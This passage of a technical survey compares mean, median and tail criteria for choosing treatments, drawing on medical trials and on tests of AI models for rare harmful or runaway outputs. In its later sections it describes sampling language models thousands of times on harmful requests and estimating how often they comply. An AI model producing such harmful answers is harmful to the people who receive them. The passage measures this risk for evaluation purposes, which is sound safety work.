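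In practice, analysts assume that similar people respond similarly, and estimate each subgroup's response partly from data on similar subgroups. Hatamyar and Kreif (2023), in *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes*, tested how well this works for outcomes such as infant death, where most observations carry little information. They simulated data with a known best policy and compared several machine-learning methods by how much of that policy's benefit each one achieved.

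One common approach gives each person a doubly robust score, which is a predicted effect plus a correction for the prediction error. The correction divides by the probability of the treatment the person received, so if 10% of people receive the treatment, one unexpected death among them adds about 10 to that person's score, while most other scores stay near 0. Hatamyar and Kreif found that decision trees built from these scores did worse than trees built from estimated conditional effects, which smooth the scores over similar people. Among the methods for estimating these effects, causal forests and a normalised doubly robust learner did well across settings. Bayesian additive regression trees did poorly, although earlier work suggested they would suit rare outcomes. When the treatment affected everyone alike, treating each person with a favourable estimated effect worked better than using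 the decision trees.

They then applied the methods to subsidised health insurance and infant mortality in Indonesia, where an earlier analysis had not attempted to estimate effects for different kinds of people because deaths were too rare. All of this work concerns the mean of a yes-or-no outcome. Smoothing probably has a drawback for rare severe harm, because a method that spreads one death over many similar people also understates a danger specific to a few of them.

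### What the company could claim

Suppose the company runs 3,000 trials in a single subgroup and every user gains 1. Then, with 95% confidence, at most about one user in 1,000 does worse than +1. All the certificates follow from this bound. The company can report the largest loss at which its conclusion would still hold, without having to guess the worst possible loss. For the mean, that loss is about $n/3$, where $n$ is the number of trials.

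| Criterion | What the company could claim at 95% confidence | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Median | At least half of users gain. | How everyone else fares |
| 5% quantile | More than 95% of users gain. | How the remaining users fare |
| Harm rate | The adviser harms at most about one user in 1,000. | How badly it harms them, and who they are |
| Mean | The average outcome is positive, provided that nobody loses more than about 1,000. | Whether larger losses occur, and whether the gains of some justify the losses of others |
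| 5% CVaR | The worst-off 5% gain on average, provided that nobody loses more than about 49. | Whether larger losses occur, and how losses are spread within the worst-off 5% |

The claims about the median and the 5% quantile are true but much weaker than the data allow, since 3,000 clean trials support a limit of one in 1,000 on the harm rate. All five claims apply only to people like the testers. If potential victims are ten times as common among the public as among the testers, the limit rises to one in 100, and the mean is certain to be positive only if nobody loses more than about 100.

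## Simulations and clinical-trial data that compare the criteria

In a simulation, researchers choose the outcome distributions, so they know the best policy under each criterion and can count how often a learning method fails to find it. Clinical trials provide real outcomes, but the best policy is unknown. Researchers have used both to compare mean, median and tail criteria, though mostly on harms that are neither rare nor severe.

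### Simulations in which every criterion favours the same policy

Liu and Kennedy's own simulation compares two ways of estimating the ACME of a fixed policy. One plugs estimated medians into the formula, and the other also corrects for errors in those medians. The corrected version converged faster to the true value. The simulation does not compare criteria, because its treatment multiplies the mean and every quantile of a person's outcome distribution by about 2.7, so any sensible criterion leads to treating everyone.

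Fang and colleagues test many more methods. In their three main settings the outcome is

$$Y = 1 + X_1 + X_2 + A\,\delta(X) + \varepsilon,$$

where $A$ is +1 for one treatment and −1 for the other. The noise $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution under both treatments. Switching treatments therefore moves a person's whole outcome distribution up or down by $2\delta(X)$ and leaves its shape alone. As under Xiao and colleagues' assumption, all the criteria then share one correct rule, which is to follow the sign of $\delta(X)$, and only the learning method can go wrong.

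The first setting has normal noise. The third has lognormal noise with a median of 1, a mean of about 7.4 and a standard deviation of about 54, while $\delta$ never exceeds 3 in absolute value, so a few people have extremely good outcomes unrelated to their treatment. The table gives the share of people to whom each learned rule assigns the wrong treatment, averaged over 100 repetitions. Each rule is trained on 1,000 people with ten covariates. A coin toss would assign the wrong treatment to 50% of people.

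| Method | What it targets | Errors with normal noise | Errors with heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised least squares | Mean | 3.4% | 43.2% |
| Residual weighted learning | Mean | 5.1% | 39.6% |
| Quantile regression | Median | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| Quantile regression | 10% quantile | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Direct CVaR learning | 10% CVaR | 9.2% | 19.0% |
| Distributional random forest | Mean | 7.5% | 37.2% |
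| Distributional random forest | 10% CVaR | 8.5% | 11.8% |

With normal noise, the median does almost as well as the mean. With heavy tails, the two standard mean-based methods do little better than the coin. The forest rows give the clearest comparison, because the forest derives both rules from the same estimates of the whole outcome distributions. Using the mean instead of the CVaR triples the errors.

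Median regression is the better way to learn the rule here, even for someone who cares only about the mean. Its rule achieves a mean outcome of 9.20, compared with 8.67 for least squares and 9.24 for the correct rule. But this depends on the treatment shifting each person's outcome distribution without changing its shape. If the treatment itself causes the rare extremes, a method that ignores them may give a very precise estimate of the wrong rule.

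Heavy tails can also make average outcomes too noisy to rank treatment rules. Qi and colleagues simulate a case in which the spread of the lognormal noise varies with the covariates. A mean-based method with a flexible decision boundary gave half of all people the wrong treatment, yet it had the highest average outcome, at about 241,197. A rule that gave equal weight to the mean and the 50% CVaR gave 17% of people the wrong treatment and averaged about 240,600. Qi and colleagues suggest that mean-based methods may achieve high averages by ignoring people at high risk. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the standard deviation across repetitions was over two million, and in this design the rule with fewer errors should also have the higher true mean.

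Another simulation approximates bad records by adding lognormal noise to the training data for 30% of people, but not to the test data, so extremes in the training data are misleading. The two mean-based methods have error rates of about 40%, compared with 19% for a 50% CVaR rule.

The success of low-quantile rules in these simulations does not carry over to rare severe harm, because the added heavy-tailed noise is always positive, which makes the extremes windfalls. If we reversed the sign of the noise in Fang and colleagues' third setting, the extremes would be disasters. By symmetry, median regression would still make about 7% errors, but the 10% quantile would lose its advantage because it would lie in the long tail, where outcomes are sparse. Its standard error is about a tenth of the median's in the original setting. After the reversal, it would be about 18 times the median's and nearly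 as large as the mean's.

Tail rules can also fail without heavy tails. In a setting with normal noise, a curved decision boundary and 300 covariates, the forest's mean rule chooses the wrong treatment for 19% of people. In all 100 repetitions, the forest's 10% CVaR rule gives everyone the same treatment, which is wrong for half of them.

### Simulations in which the criteria disagree

*Learning Robust Treatment Rules for Censored Data* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which two criteria for survival time choose different treatments. For men, the random part of the outcome follows $N(1, 1)$ under the first treatment and $N(0.95, 0.5)$ under the second. For women, the two distributions are swapped. The mean rule gives men the first treatment because its mean is slightly higher. A rule that maximises the average survival of the worst-off half gives them the second,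 whose results vary less. The example has no median rule, but the median of a normal distribution equals its mean, so a median rule would agree with the mean rule. The median's robustness to outliers does not protect against a treatment that spreads everybody's outcomes more widely.

In an appendix, Fang and colleagues study a more elaborate design, which they take from Xiao, Zhang and Lu. Here $A$ is 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment, and

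$$Y = b(X) + (A - 0.5)(0.5 + 2X_1 - X_2) + (1 + 5A X_1^2)\,\varepsilon .$$

The covariates $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uniform between −1 and 1, and the baseline

$$b(X) = \left(\frac{1 + X_1 + 2X_2}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\sin(\pi X_1 - \pi X_2)}{2} + 1$$

is the same with or without treatment. The noise $\varepsilon$ is an exponential variable minus 1, so it has mean 0, never falls below −1 and has a long tail upwards. Treatment changes the average outcome and also multiplies the noise by up to six, depending on $X_1$.

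For each criterion, let $t$ be its value for the noise alone. The effect of treatment on a person's criterion value is then

$$0.5 + 2X_1 - X_2 + 5X_1^2\,t .$$

The value of $t$ is 0 for the mean, −0.31 for the median, −0.89 for the 10% quantile and −0.95 for the 10% CVaR. The criteria differ most when $X_1$ is far from zero, where the treatment makes people's outcomes most erratic.

Fang and colleagues trained each method on 800 people, tested it on 10,000 and repeated this 100 times. For the mean, penalised least squares had the lowest error rate at 5.6%, compared with 10.4% for the forest. For the 10% quantile, the error rate was 9.9% for the forest and 39.6% for linear quantile regression. For the 10% CVaR, it was 11.7% for the forest and 29.6% for Qi and colleagues' direct method. The correct rule for the mean has a straight boundary, which suits linear methods, but the correct rules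 for the quantile and CVaR have curved ones. A company could therefore pick the right criterion and still learn a bad policy because its method can fit only straight boundaries.

The published comparison doesn't include a median rule, but we can derive one from the formula. The table shows how each criterion's correct rule would perform if the distributions were known exactly. The last three columns give the averages, across people, of the conditional mean, median and 10% CVaR.

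| Rule | Share treated | Mean | ACME | Average 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the mean | 62.5% | 2.24 | 1.66 | 0.44 |
| Correct for the median | 59% | 2.23 | 1.66 | 0.47 |
| Correct for the 10% CVaR | 34% | 1.84 | 1.47 | 0.70 |
| Treat nobody | 0% | 1.42 | 1.11 | 0.47 |

The mean and median rules lead to different decisions for only 3.4% of people. Both rules treat many people even though treatment makes their worst outcomes worse, and the median rule scores about the same on CVaR as treating nobody. The CVaR rule protects against the worst outcomes but lowers the mean outcome by 0.40.

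But the harm in this design is mild and common. The noise lowers a treated person's outcome by at most 6, and it is negative for 63% of people. The rare extremes are again large gains.

None of these simulations tests a median rule against rare severe harm. Small changes to the same code would make this possible: the treatment could cause a very large loss to a small share of people, and the mean, median and tail rules could then be scored on every criterion. The training sets would have to be large, because with 500 treated people in each and a harm that affects one in 1,000, 61% of the sets would include nobody who was harmed.

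### Three analyses of one HIV trial

ACTG 175 was a randomised trial of four treatments in 2,139 adults with HIV: zidovudine alone, didanosine alone, and zidovudine combined with either didanosine or zalcitabine. Several groups of statisticians have used its data to illustrate their methods, usually with CD4 cell count as the outcome.

Liu and Kennedy compare zidovudine alone with what they call combination therapies. They put a patient's chance of being in the combination group at 75%, which implies that the group includes the patients on didanosine alone. The outcome is the CD4 count after about 96 weeks. Among women, the mean count was 341 in the combination group and 292 on zidovudine alone, while the medians were 313 and 312. From these results, they conclude that responses are skewed and that the median may therefore be more useful.

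The difference of 49 between the means may partly reflect dangerously low counts among some women on zidovudine alone, which a doctor would not want to disregard. The mean in that group was 20 below the median, so the shortfalls below the median must have added up to more than the excesses above it. In the combination group, the mean was 28 above the median. These two gaps and the difference of 1 between the medians add up to the 49. Some of the difference may also come from a few women who did extremely well on the combinations, which is the kind of influence Liu and Kennedy want to limit. The means and medians cannot show how much the very low and very high counts each contributed.

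The figures for all women also pool patients who differ in age, weight, earlier treatment and initial CD4 count. The proposed rule compares medians among patients who are alike in these respects, so the figures are a better illustration of skew than of the rule.

Liu and Kennedy then estimate the ACME of five policies. The median-optimal policy has the highest value, 342.4 with a 95% margin of 8.2. The mean-optimal policy and the policy of giving everyone the second treatment have slightly lower values. Giving nobody the second treatment does substantially worse than the trial's random assignment. These results support the combination group's treatments over zidovudine alone, but they are of little help in choosing between mean and median. The median rule's lead is small even though the comparison uses its own criterion. Liu and Kennedy do not also score the policies by their means or lower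 tails, so readers cannot see what the median rule gives up.

Missing data are a bigger problem. The analysis excludes the 37% of the 2,139 patients who had no recorded outcome, leaving 1,342. Anyone who died or became too ill to attend before week 96 would have no count, so the exclusions may remove some of the worst outcomes. The median for all patients would be the 20% quantile of the recorded counts if every excluded patient would have had a low count, and the 80% quantile if they would all have had high counts. Since a median depends only on ranks, an analyst could at least include the deaths by ranking them below every CD4 count.

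Fang and colleagues use the 1,046 patients who received zidovudine with either didanosine or zalcitabine, and ask which pair each patient should get. Their outcome is the change in CD4 count from the start of the trial. They split the patients at random 200 times, each time learning rules from 80% and evaluating them on the other 20%. The table shows three rules they derived from the same forest. The third uses cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which losses count more than equal gains and small probabilities get extra weight. Standard deviations across the 200 splits are in brackets.

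| Criterion behind the rule | Share assigned didanosine pair | Mean change in CD4 count | 25% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98% | 54.0 (12.3) | −108.8 (21.5) |
| 25% CVaR | 58% | 45.0 (12.9) | −105.4 (17.2) |
| Prospect theory | 86% | 53.6 (12.2) | −104.6 (19.7) |

The choice of criterion strongly affects which treatment patients receive. Under the mean rule, nearly everyone receives the didanosine pair, compared with little more than half under the CVaR rule. The effect on outcomes is far less clear. Compared with the mean rule, the CVaR rule has a mean that is 9.1 lower, about 0.7 of a standard deviation, and a CVaR that is 3.4 better, less than 0.2 of a standard deviation. The prospect-theory rule has a slightly better CVaR than the CVaR rule, and its mean is only slightly below the mean rule's.

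All the rules were tested on the same splits, so the differences between rules may vary less from split to split than each rule's own values do. Even so, each evaluation of the tail uses few people. A test set has about 209 patients, and roughly half of them received the pair that a given rule recommends. The worst quarter of that half is about 26 people. Running 200 splits does not add patients, because each split reuses the same 1,046.

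Qi and colleagues analysed the same 1,046 patients, with the CD4 count at about 25 weeks as the outcome. Their 50% CVaR rule achieved an average count of 401.7, compared with 401.1 and 400.8 for two mean-based rules. The 10% quantiles were 217.0, 216.0 and 215.7, respectively. The reported standard errors are below 0.1, but they measure how much an average over 200 repetitions would vary, not how the rules would perform on a new group of patients. A gain of one cell per cubic millimetre is tiny when the normal range is 500 to 1,500. The histogram of counts has its long tail on the favourable side, like the noise in the simulations.

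CD4 counts are a poor test of protection against catastrophe because they cannot fall below zero and do not capture the worst outcome a patient can have. The trial shows that different criteria can lead to very different prescriptions for real patients, but it is too small, and its outcome too mild, to show which criterion would prevent disasters.

### Harm rates when the outcome is death

Wu and colleagues use simulations to compare the mean rule with their rules that cap the treatment harm rate. Both potential outcomes are known in the simulations, so they can count the people harmed. With a cap of 5%, the harm rate fell from about 15% under the mean rule to about 5%, while the share of people with a good outcome fell from about 56% to 52%. Wu and colleagues call this a minor trade-off. Half of all people in their design would do well without treatment, so it follows that the mean rule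 helps about 21 people in 100 and harms 15, while the capped rule helps about 7 and harms 5. The cap therefore spares about ten people in 100 from harm, but about 14 others lose a benefit. Whether that is minor depends on how much worse it is to cause a bad outcome than to fail to prevent one.

They also analyse data on right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart to measure pressure and blood flow. The data cover 5,735 critically ill patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure within 24 hours of admission. In all, 1,918 patients died within 30 days. Connors and colleagues used the same data in 1996 to argue that the procedure might be ineffective and might even harm many patients.

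Wu and colleagues fit models that predict survival with and without the procedure from 50 covariates. Under the mean rule, 75% of patients would get the procedure, about twice the 38% who actually had it. Under the two most cautious rules with a harm cap of 5%, 38% to 40% would get it, roughly as many as the doctors treated, but they would be different patients. Predicted survival would be higher than under the doctors' choices, and the estimated harm rate would be lower. With a cap of 2%, far fewer patients would get the procedure under these two rules.

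Three estimates put the harm rate of the doctors' actual decisions between 5.5% and 7.9% of all patients, or between 14% and 21% of those who had the procedure. These estimates depend on assumptions about the correlation between a patient's two potential outcomes, so they are not a reliable count of deaths that the procedure caused. The highest is the worst case that the fitted models allow, the middle one assumes no correlation, and the lowest assumes a correlation of at least 0.1. If patients who would survive without the procedure are much more likely than other patients to survive with it, the true rate could be far below all three.

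The comparison of survival rates also favours the mean rule almost by construction, because Wu and colleagues score each policy using predicted survival, and the mean rule picks the option with the higher predicted survival for each patient. Doctors chose who had the procedure, so if they chose sicker patients in ways the 50 covariates do not record, the predictions are wrong. The application shows how a harm cap changes a policy, but it cannot establish that the capped policy would have saved lives.

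Death is severe but not rare among these patients. A third of them died, so for the whole group the median outcome is survival and the 5% CVaR is death. Neither would change if mortality fell from 33% to 30% or rose to 40%.

### The sepsis drug Xigris

Wu and colleagues also cite the sepsis drug Xigris as a real case in which a good average concealed harm. In its trial, sepsis mortality fell by 6 percentage points, and the investigators stopped the trial early because the drug seemed so effective. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2001. A separate analysis then linked it to an increase of 1.5 percentage points in serious bleeding, and the manufacturer withdrew it worldwide in 2011.

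Wu and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to growing evidence of adverse effects, but the title of the FDA notice they cite has a different reason, "failure to show a survival benefit". Xigris would be an example of a mean that hid harm to a minority if bleeding had been the reason. But if the survival benefit itself was in doubt, the more basic problem was that later evidence did not support the first estimate of the mean.

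The original estimate of a 6-point reduction was uncertain. If the 1,690 patients were split equally between the two arms, a 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 2 to 10 points. Stopping a trial because the results look good also tends to exaggerate the benefit, since a trial is more likely to stop when chance has favoured the treatment.

Neither the median nor a 5% tail average would have led to a better decision from the same mortality data. Most patients survived in both arms, so the median outcome was survival with or without Xigris. More than 5% died in both arms, so the worst-off 5% all died in each. A regulator using either criterion would have found no difference between the arms, whether the drug saved 6% of patients, saved nobody or killed a few. The worst-case harm rate was 25%, so a strict cap on that rate would have kept Xigris off the market whether or not the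 drug harmed anyone.

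## Tests of AI models that measure typical and worst outcomes

A clinical trial usually observes each patient under one treatment, but a tester can put the same question to an AI model ten thousand times. Tests of AI models can therefore detect harms too rare for trials to show. How the testers summarise the answers determines whether a published score reflects those harms.

### Scores that describe the middle

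Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, often tested programs on a set of video games and reported the median score, so that one enormous score could not dominate the result. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) objected in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a program could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing the median. They recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This is sensible for comparing learning methods, where a bad run only wastes computing time. As a safety measure, it would have a milder form of the median's defect, because it ignores how bad the worst 25% of runs are.

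METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a 50% time horizon for AI agents. This is the length of task that an agent completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. The median attempt succeeds on shorter tasks and fails on longer ones. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is several times shorter and corresponds to the 20% quantile of attempts. Both horizons measure ability and do not depend on what the agent does when it fails, so an agent that gives up can have the same horizon as one that deletes the user's files.

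Grading can also introduce a median into a safety score. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks deal with unreliable graders mainly through voting schemes and measures of agreement. When three judges mark an answer as harmful or harmless, the majority vote is the median of their marks. It discards a lone judge's dissenting mark, whether that mark is a careless error or a correct warning.

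### Does the mean hide the tail?

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) argue that average scores hide rare but severe failures. They gave 11 language models 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects and collected one answer per prompt from each model. Three AI judges graded every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, on scales from 0 to 1.

Instead of a vote, they combine the three judges' scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ with a formula that gives more weight to the most severe one:

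$$h = 0.2\,\ln\!\left(\frac{e^{s_1/0.2} + e^{s_2/0.2} + e^{s_3/0.2}}{3}\right).$$

If two judges give 0 and the third gives 0.9, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.30, but this formula gives 0.68. They then add up the four kinds of harm on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{harm score} = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} \ln\!\left(1 - h_i + 10^{-6}\right).$$

Higher scores are worse, so the tail is the 5% of prompts with the highest scores, about 45 of them. The table gives each model's mean score, tail average and average rank. The ranks come from ordering the 11 models from least to most harmful on every prompt.

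| Model | Mean harm score | Average over the worst 5% | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 4.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 5.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 4.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 5.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 5.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 6.39 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 6.62 |
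| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 6.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 7.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 8.27 |

In this test, the tail averages added very little information to the means. The rankings by mean and by tail average differ only in the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose means are almost equal and whose tail averages have overlapping 95% intervals. Abhishek and colleagues give gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as an example in which the tail leads to a different decision, but these two models rank seventh and eighth on both measures. They also report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but every pair in their table that differs by that much in the tail also differs at least 2.8-fold in the mean.

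Other choices affect the ranking as much or more. Averaging over the worst 10% or 2.5% instead of the worst 5% also swaps one pair of adjacent models. Leaving out the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reverses the order of three pairs. This matters because these two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also among the models tested.

Medians appear only in box plots, without numerical values. The closest substitute is the average rank, which ignores how much worse one answer is than another. It still puts the models in almost the same order as the tail average does, with two pairs reversed.

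The mean did well partly because the worst prompts contribute much of it. The worst 5% of prompts contribute more than half of the mean score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about a fifth for Llama 3.1 405B. Models that do badly on the worst prompts also tend to do badly on the others. However, measures of typical and worst outcomes do not always agree. Zhou (2026) reports in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that Nitsure and colleagues (2024) found that rankings by tail average disagreed with rankings by average win rate.

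The weight given to the worst possible answer depends on the constant $10^{-6}$, which is included only to keep the logarithm finite. On one dimension, a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to an answer's total, a score of 0.99 adds 4.6, and a score of 1 adds 13.8. If the constant were $10^{-9}$, a score of 1 would add 20.7. A tail average is more sensitive to this choice than a mean.

### When a tail average repeats the mean

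Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove that a tail average sometimes contains no information beyond the mean. They study agent workflows, in which a language model takes several steps, such as answering a question and then reviewing the answer, and each run ends with a score $X$. Let $x^*$ be the highest possible score, and suppose that fewer than a share $\alpha$ of runs fall short of it. The worst-off share $\alpha$ then contains all of the imperfect runs and some perfect ones, and every run outside it is perfect. Therefore

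$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) + (1-\alpha)\,x^*, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X] - (1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha}.$$

The running example meets the condition, and its 5% CVaR is 20 times the mean minus 19.

If two advisers both meet the condition and have the same top outcome, the mean and the CVaR always rank them in the same order. The median cannot rank them, because it equals the top outcome for both. When failures are this rare, a company that only wants to know which of two models is safer can use the mean without the CVaR. The CVaR is useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a positive 5% CVaR requires a mean above 0.95, whereas the mean criterion requires only a mean above 0.

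Once failures are more common than $\alpha$, the mean and the tail average can rank workflows differently. In an example from Bourigault and colleagues, 4% of runs score 0, 8% score 0.5 and 88% score 1. The mean is 0.92, and the average over the worst tenth is 0.3. A second workflow, in which 8% of runs score 0 and the rest score 1, has the same mean, but its worst tenth averages 0.2. The median is 1 for both, so only the tail average favours the first workflow, which has fewer complete failures.

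The researchers mainly aim to make good use of a limited number of tests. Complete runs seldom reach the steps where the worst failures begin, so the researchers restart the workflow at chosen steps and send more tests to those whose uncertainty affects the CVaR most. They compare this approach with one that chooses steps by their effect on the mean. For questions about company accounts, failures were usually so rare that the two approaches coincided, and the simpler, mean-based one did as well or better. For difficult multiple-choice questions, where failures were more common and confident mistakes carried a heavy penalty, a cautious version of the CVaR-based approach estimated CVaR more accurately in 23 of 24 settings.

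The method relies on a small pilot test to identify the important steps. If the pilot misses a rare failure, the method sends too few tests to the step that causes it. The cautious version limits this problem by also sending tests to the steps that runs visit most often.

### Short typical answers and runaway ones

Tests of answer length are a real case in which the median and the tail lead to different conclusions. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a model responds to a short prompt with at least 20,000 tokens, or word fragments. The harm is wasted computing rather than injury, but it is rare for many models and large when it occurs. They use a reproducible procedure to generate random strings of tokens as prompts, and they need no access to the model's internals.

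To measure a small probability, they break it into a chain of larger ones. For the model Qwen3-14B, the longest tenth of answers to the first 1,000 prompts had at least 330 tokens. The method then generated new prompts that also led to answers of that length, and a tenth of these answers had at least 562 tokens. From that level, about 39% of answers reached 20,000. The estimate is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.39 \approx 0.4\% .$$

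This took 2,800 answers. The saving over direct testing is modest when the rate is 0.4%, but it grows as the behaviour becomes rarer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the estimate was 0.03% from 3,700 answers. Ordinary testing with that many answers would have produced about one runaway answer.

The median answer was 329 tokens long for gpt-oss-20b and 386 for Nemotron-Nano-9B, but an estimated 1.8% of gpt-oss-20b's answers reached 20,000 tokens, compared with 0.9% of Nemotron's. A buyer who compared medians to save computing would therefore choose the model that produces these very long answers more often. They add at least 360 tokens to the mean length for gpt-oss-20b and about 190 for Nemotron, so their effect appears in the mean but not in the median. A third model, OLMo-3-7B, had a median answer of only 66 tokens, and about one answer in 260 reached 20,000.

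The estimates depend heavily on which language model's vocabulary the random prompt strings are built from. Nemotron's estimate rose from 0.9% to 54.5% when the strings came from its own vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as comparisons under fixed conditions, not as estimates of what happens among real users.

A comparison can be unfair even when the set of prompts is fixed. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts meant for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the model's low figure is partly due to the filter.

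### Asking the same question ten thousand times

In most of those tests, each prompt had one fixed answer. Ordinary chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless answer on one attempt and a harmful one on another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests, none of which used tricks to get around the model's safety training. For each request, they collected one deterministic answer, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 random answers. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

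| Model | One deterministic answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, not the share of all answers that were harmful. Even a request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each attempt has about a 63% chance of being counted.

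Like a median, a deterministic answer describes typical behaviour, and here it did not show how many requests carried some risk. A mean over all the random answers would include that risk but be tiny for most requests.

The same arithmetic applies to mistakes by the AI judge that grades the answers. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, and each request were sampled 10,000 times, 63% of requests that produced only harmless answers would appear to have produced a harmful one. The judge therefore has to be more accurate when more answers are sampled.

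In the table, the judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If its false-alarm rate is the same for every model, that rate can be no higher than about one in 50,000, and false alarms would account for at most 17.9% of requests for the other models too. Most of the 74% flagged for Llama must therefore be real, unless the judge makes many more mistakes with Llama's answers than with Olmo's.

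### Estimating a rare harm with fewer answers

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sample from a version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, and $q(x)$ for the probability that the altered version does. From $k$ answers of the altered version, the estimate of the original model's harm rate is

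$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that the altered version gives 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth.

Suppose that a request has only three possible answers, a refusal and two harmful replies.

| Answer | Probability in the original model | Probability in the altered version | Weight |
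|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.98% | 50% | not needed |
| Harmful reply A | 0.015% | 30% | 0.0005 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.005% | 20% | 0.00025 |

Among 1,000 answers from the altered version, we expect 300 of reply A and 200 of reply B. The estimate is then

$$\frac{300 \times 0.0005 + 200 \times 0.00025}{1{,}000} = 0.0002 ,$$

which is the original model's true harm rate of 0.02%. The standard error is about 3% of this value. With 1,000 answers from the original model, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no harm at all.

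The method can fail if the altered version rarely gives a harmful answer that the original gives. Suppose the original also gives a harmful reply C with a probability of 0.02%, but the altered version gives it only one time in a million. The true harm rate is now 0.04%. In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 answers, reply C never appears and the estimate stays near 0.02%, half the true value, without any sign that a harmful reply was missed. In the remaining tests, reply C appears with a weight of 200 and the estimate jumps to about 20%. These errors cancel on average over many tests, but a company runs only a few.

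The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Direct sampling is an imperfect standard for the rarest harms because ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harm. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

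Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the typical change, but direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates led to harmful answers sooner. In a policy analysis, a subgroup of users with the same request therefore still contains people at very different risk if the covariates do not record how they phrase it.

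### From a thousand test questions to a hundred thousand users

A company usually tests a model on far fewer questions than its users will ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the most dangerous questions in a test to the most dangerous ones a larger public would ask.

Each question $x$ has an elicitation probability $p(x)$, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that a share $1/n$ of questions reaches or exceeds, so that it roughly describes the most dangerous question among $n$. The method has four steps:

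1. Estimate $p(x)$ for every question in the test.
2. Convert each probability to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of questions with a score above $\psi$ and the slope $a$ is negative.
4. Set $S(\psi) = 1/n$ for the larger number of questions and solve for the score, then convert it back to a probability.

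The last step gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right).$$

$-\ln Q(n)$ is proportional to $n^{1/a}$, so it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in $n$. Suppose that in a test the elicitation probability is one in a million for the most dangerous question in 100 and one in 10,000 for the most dangerous in 1,000. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the probability is about 0.2% for the most dangerous question in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000. A test of 1,000 questions with one answer each would probably have produced no dangerous answers.

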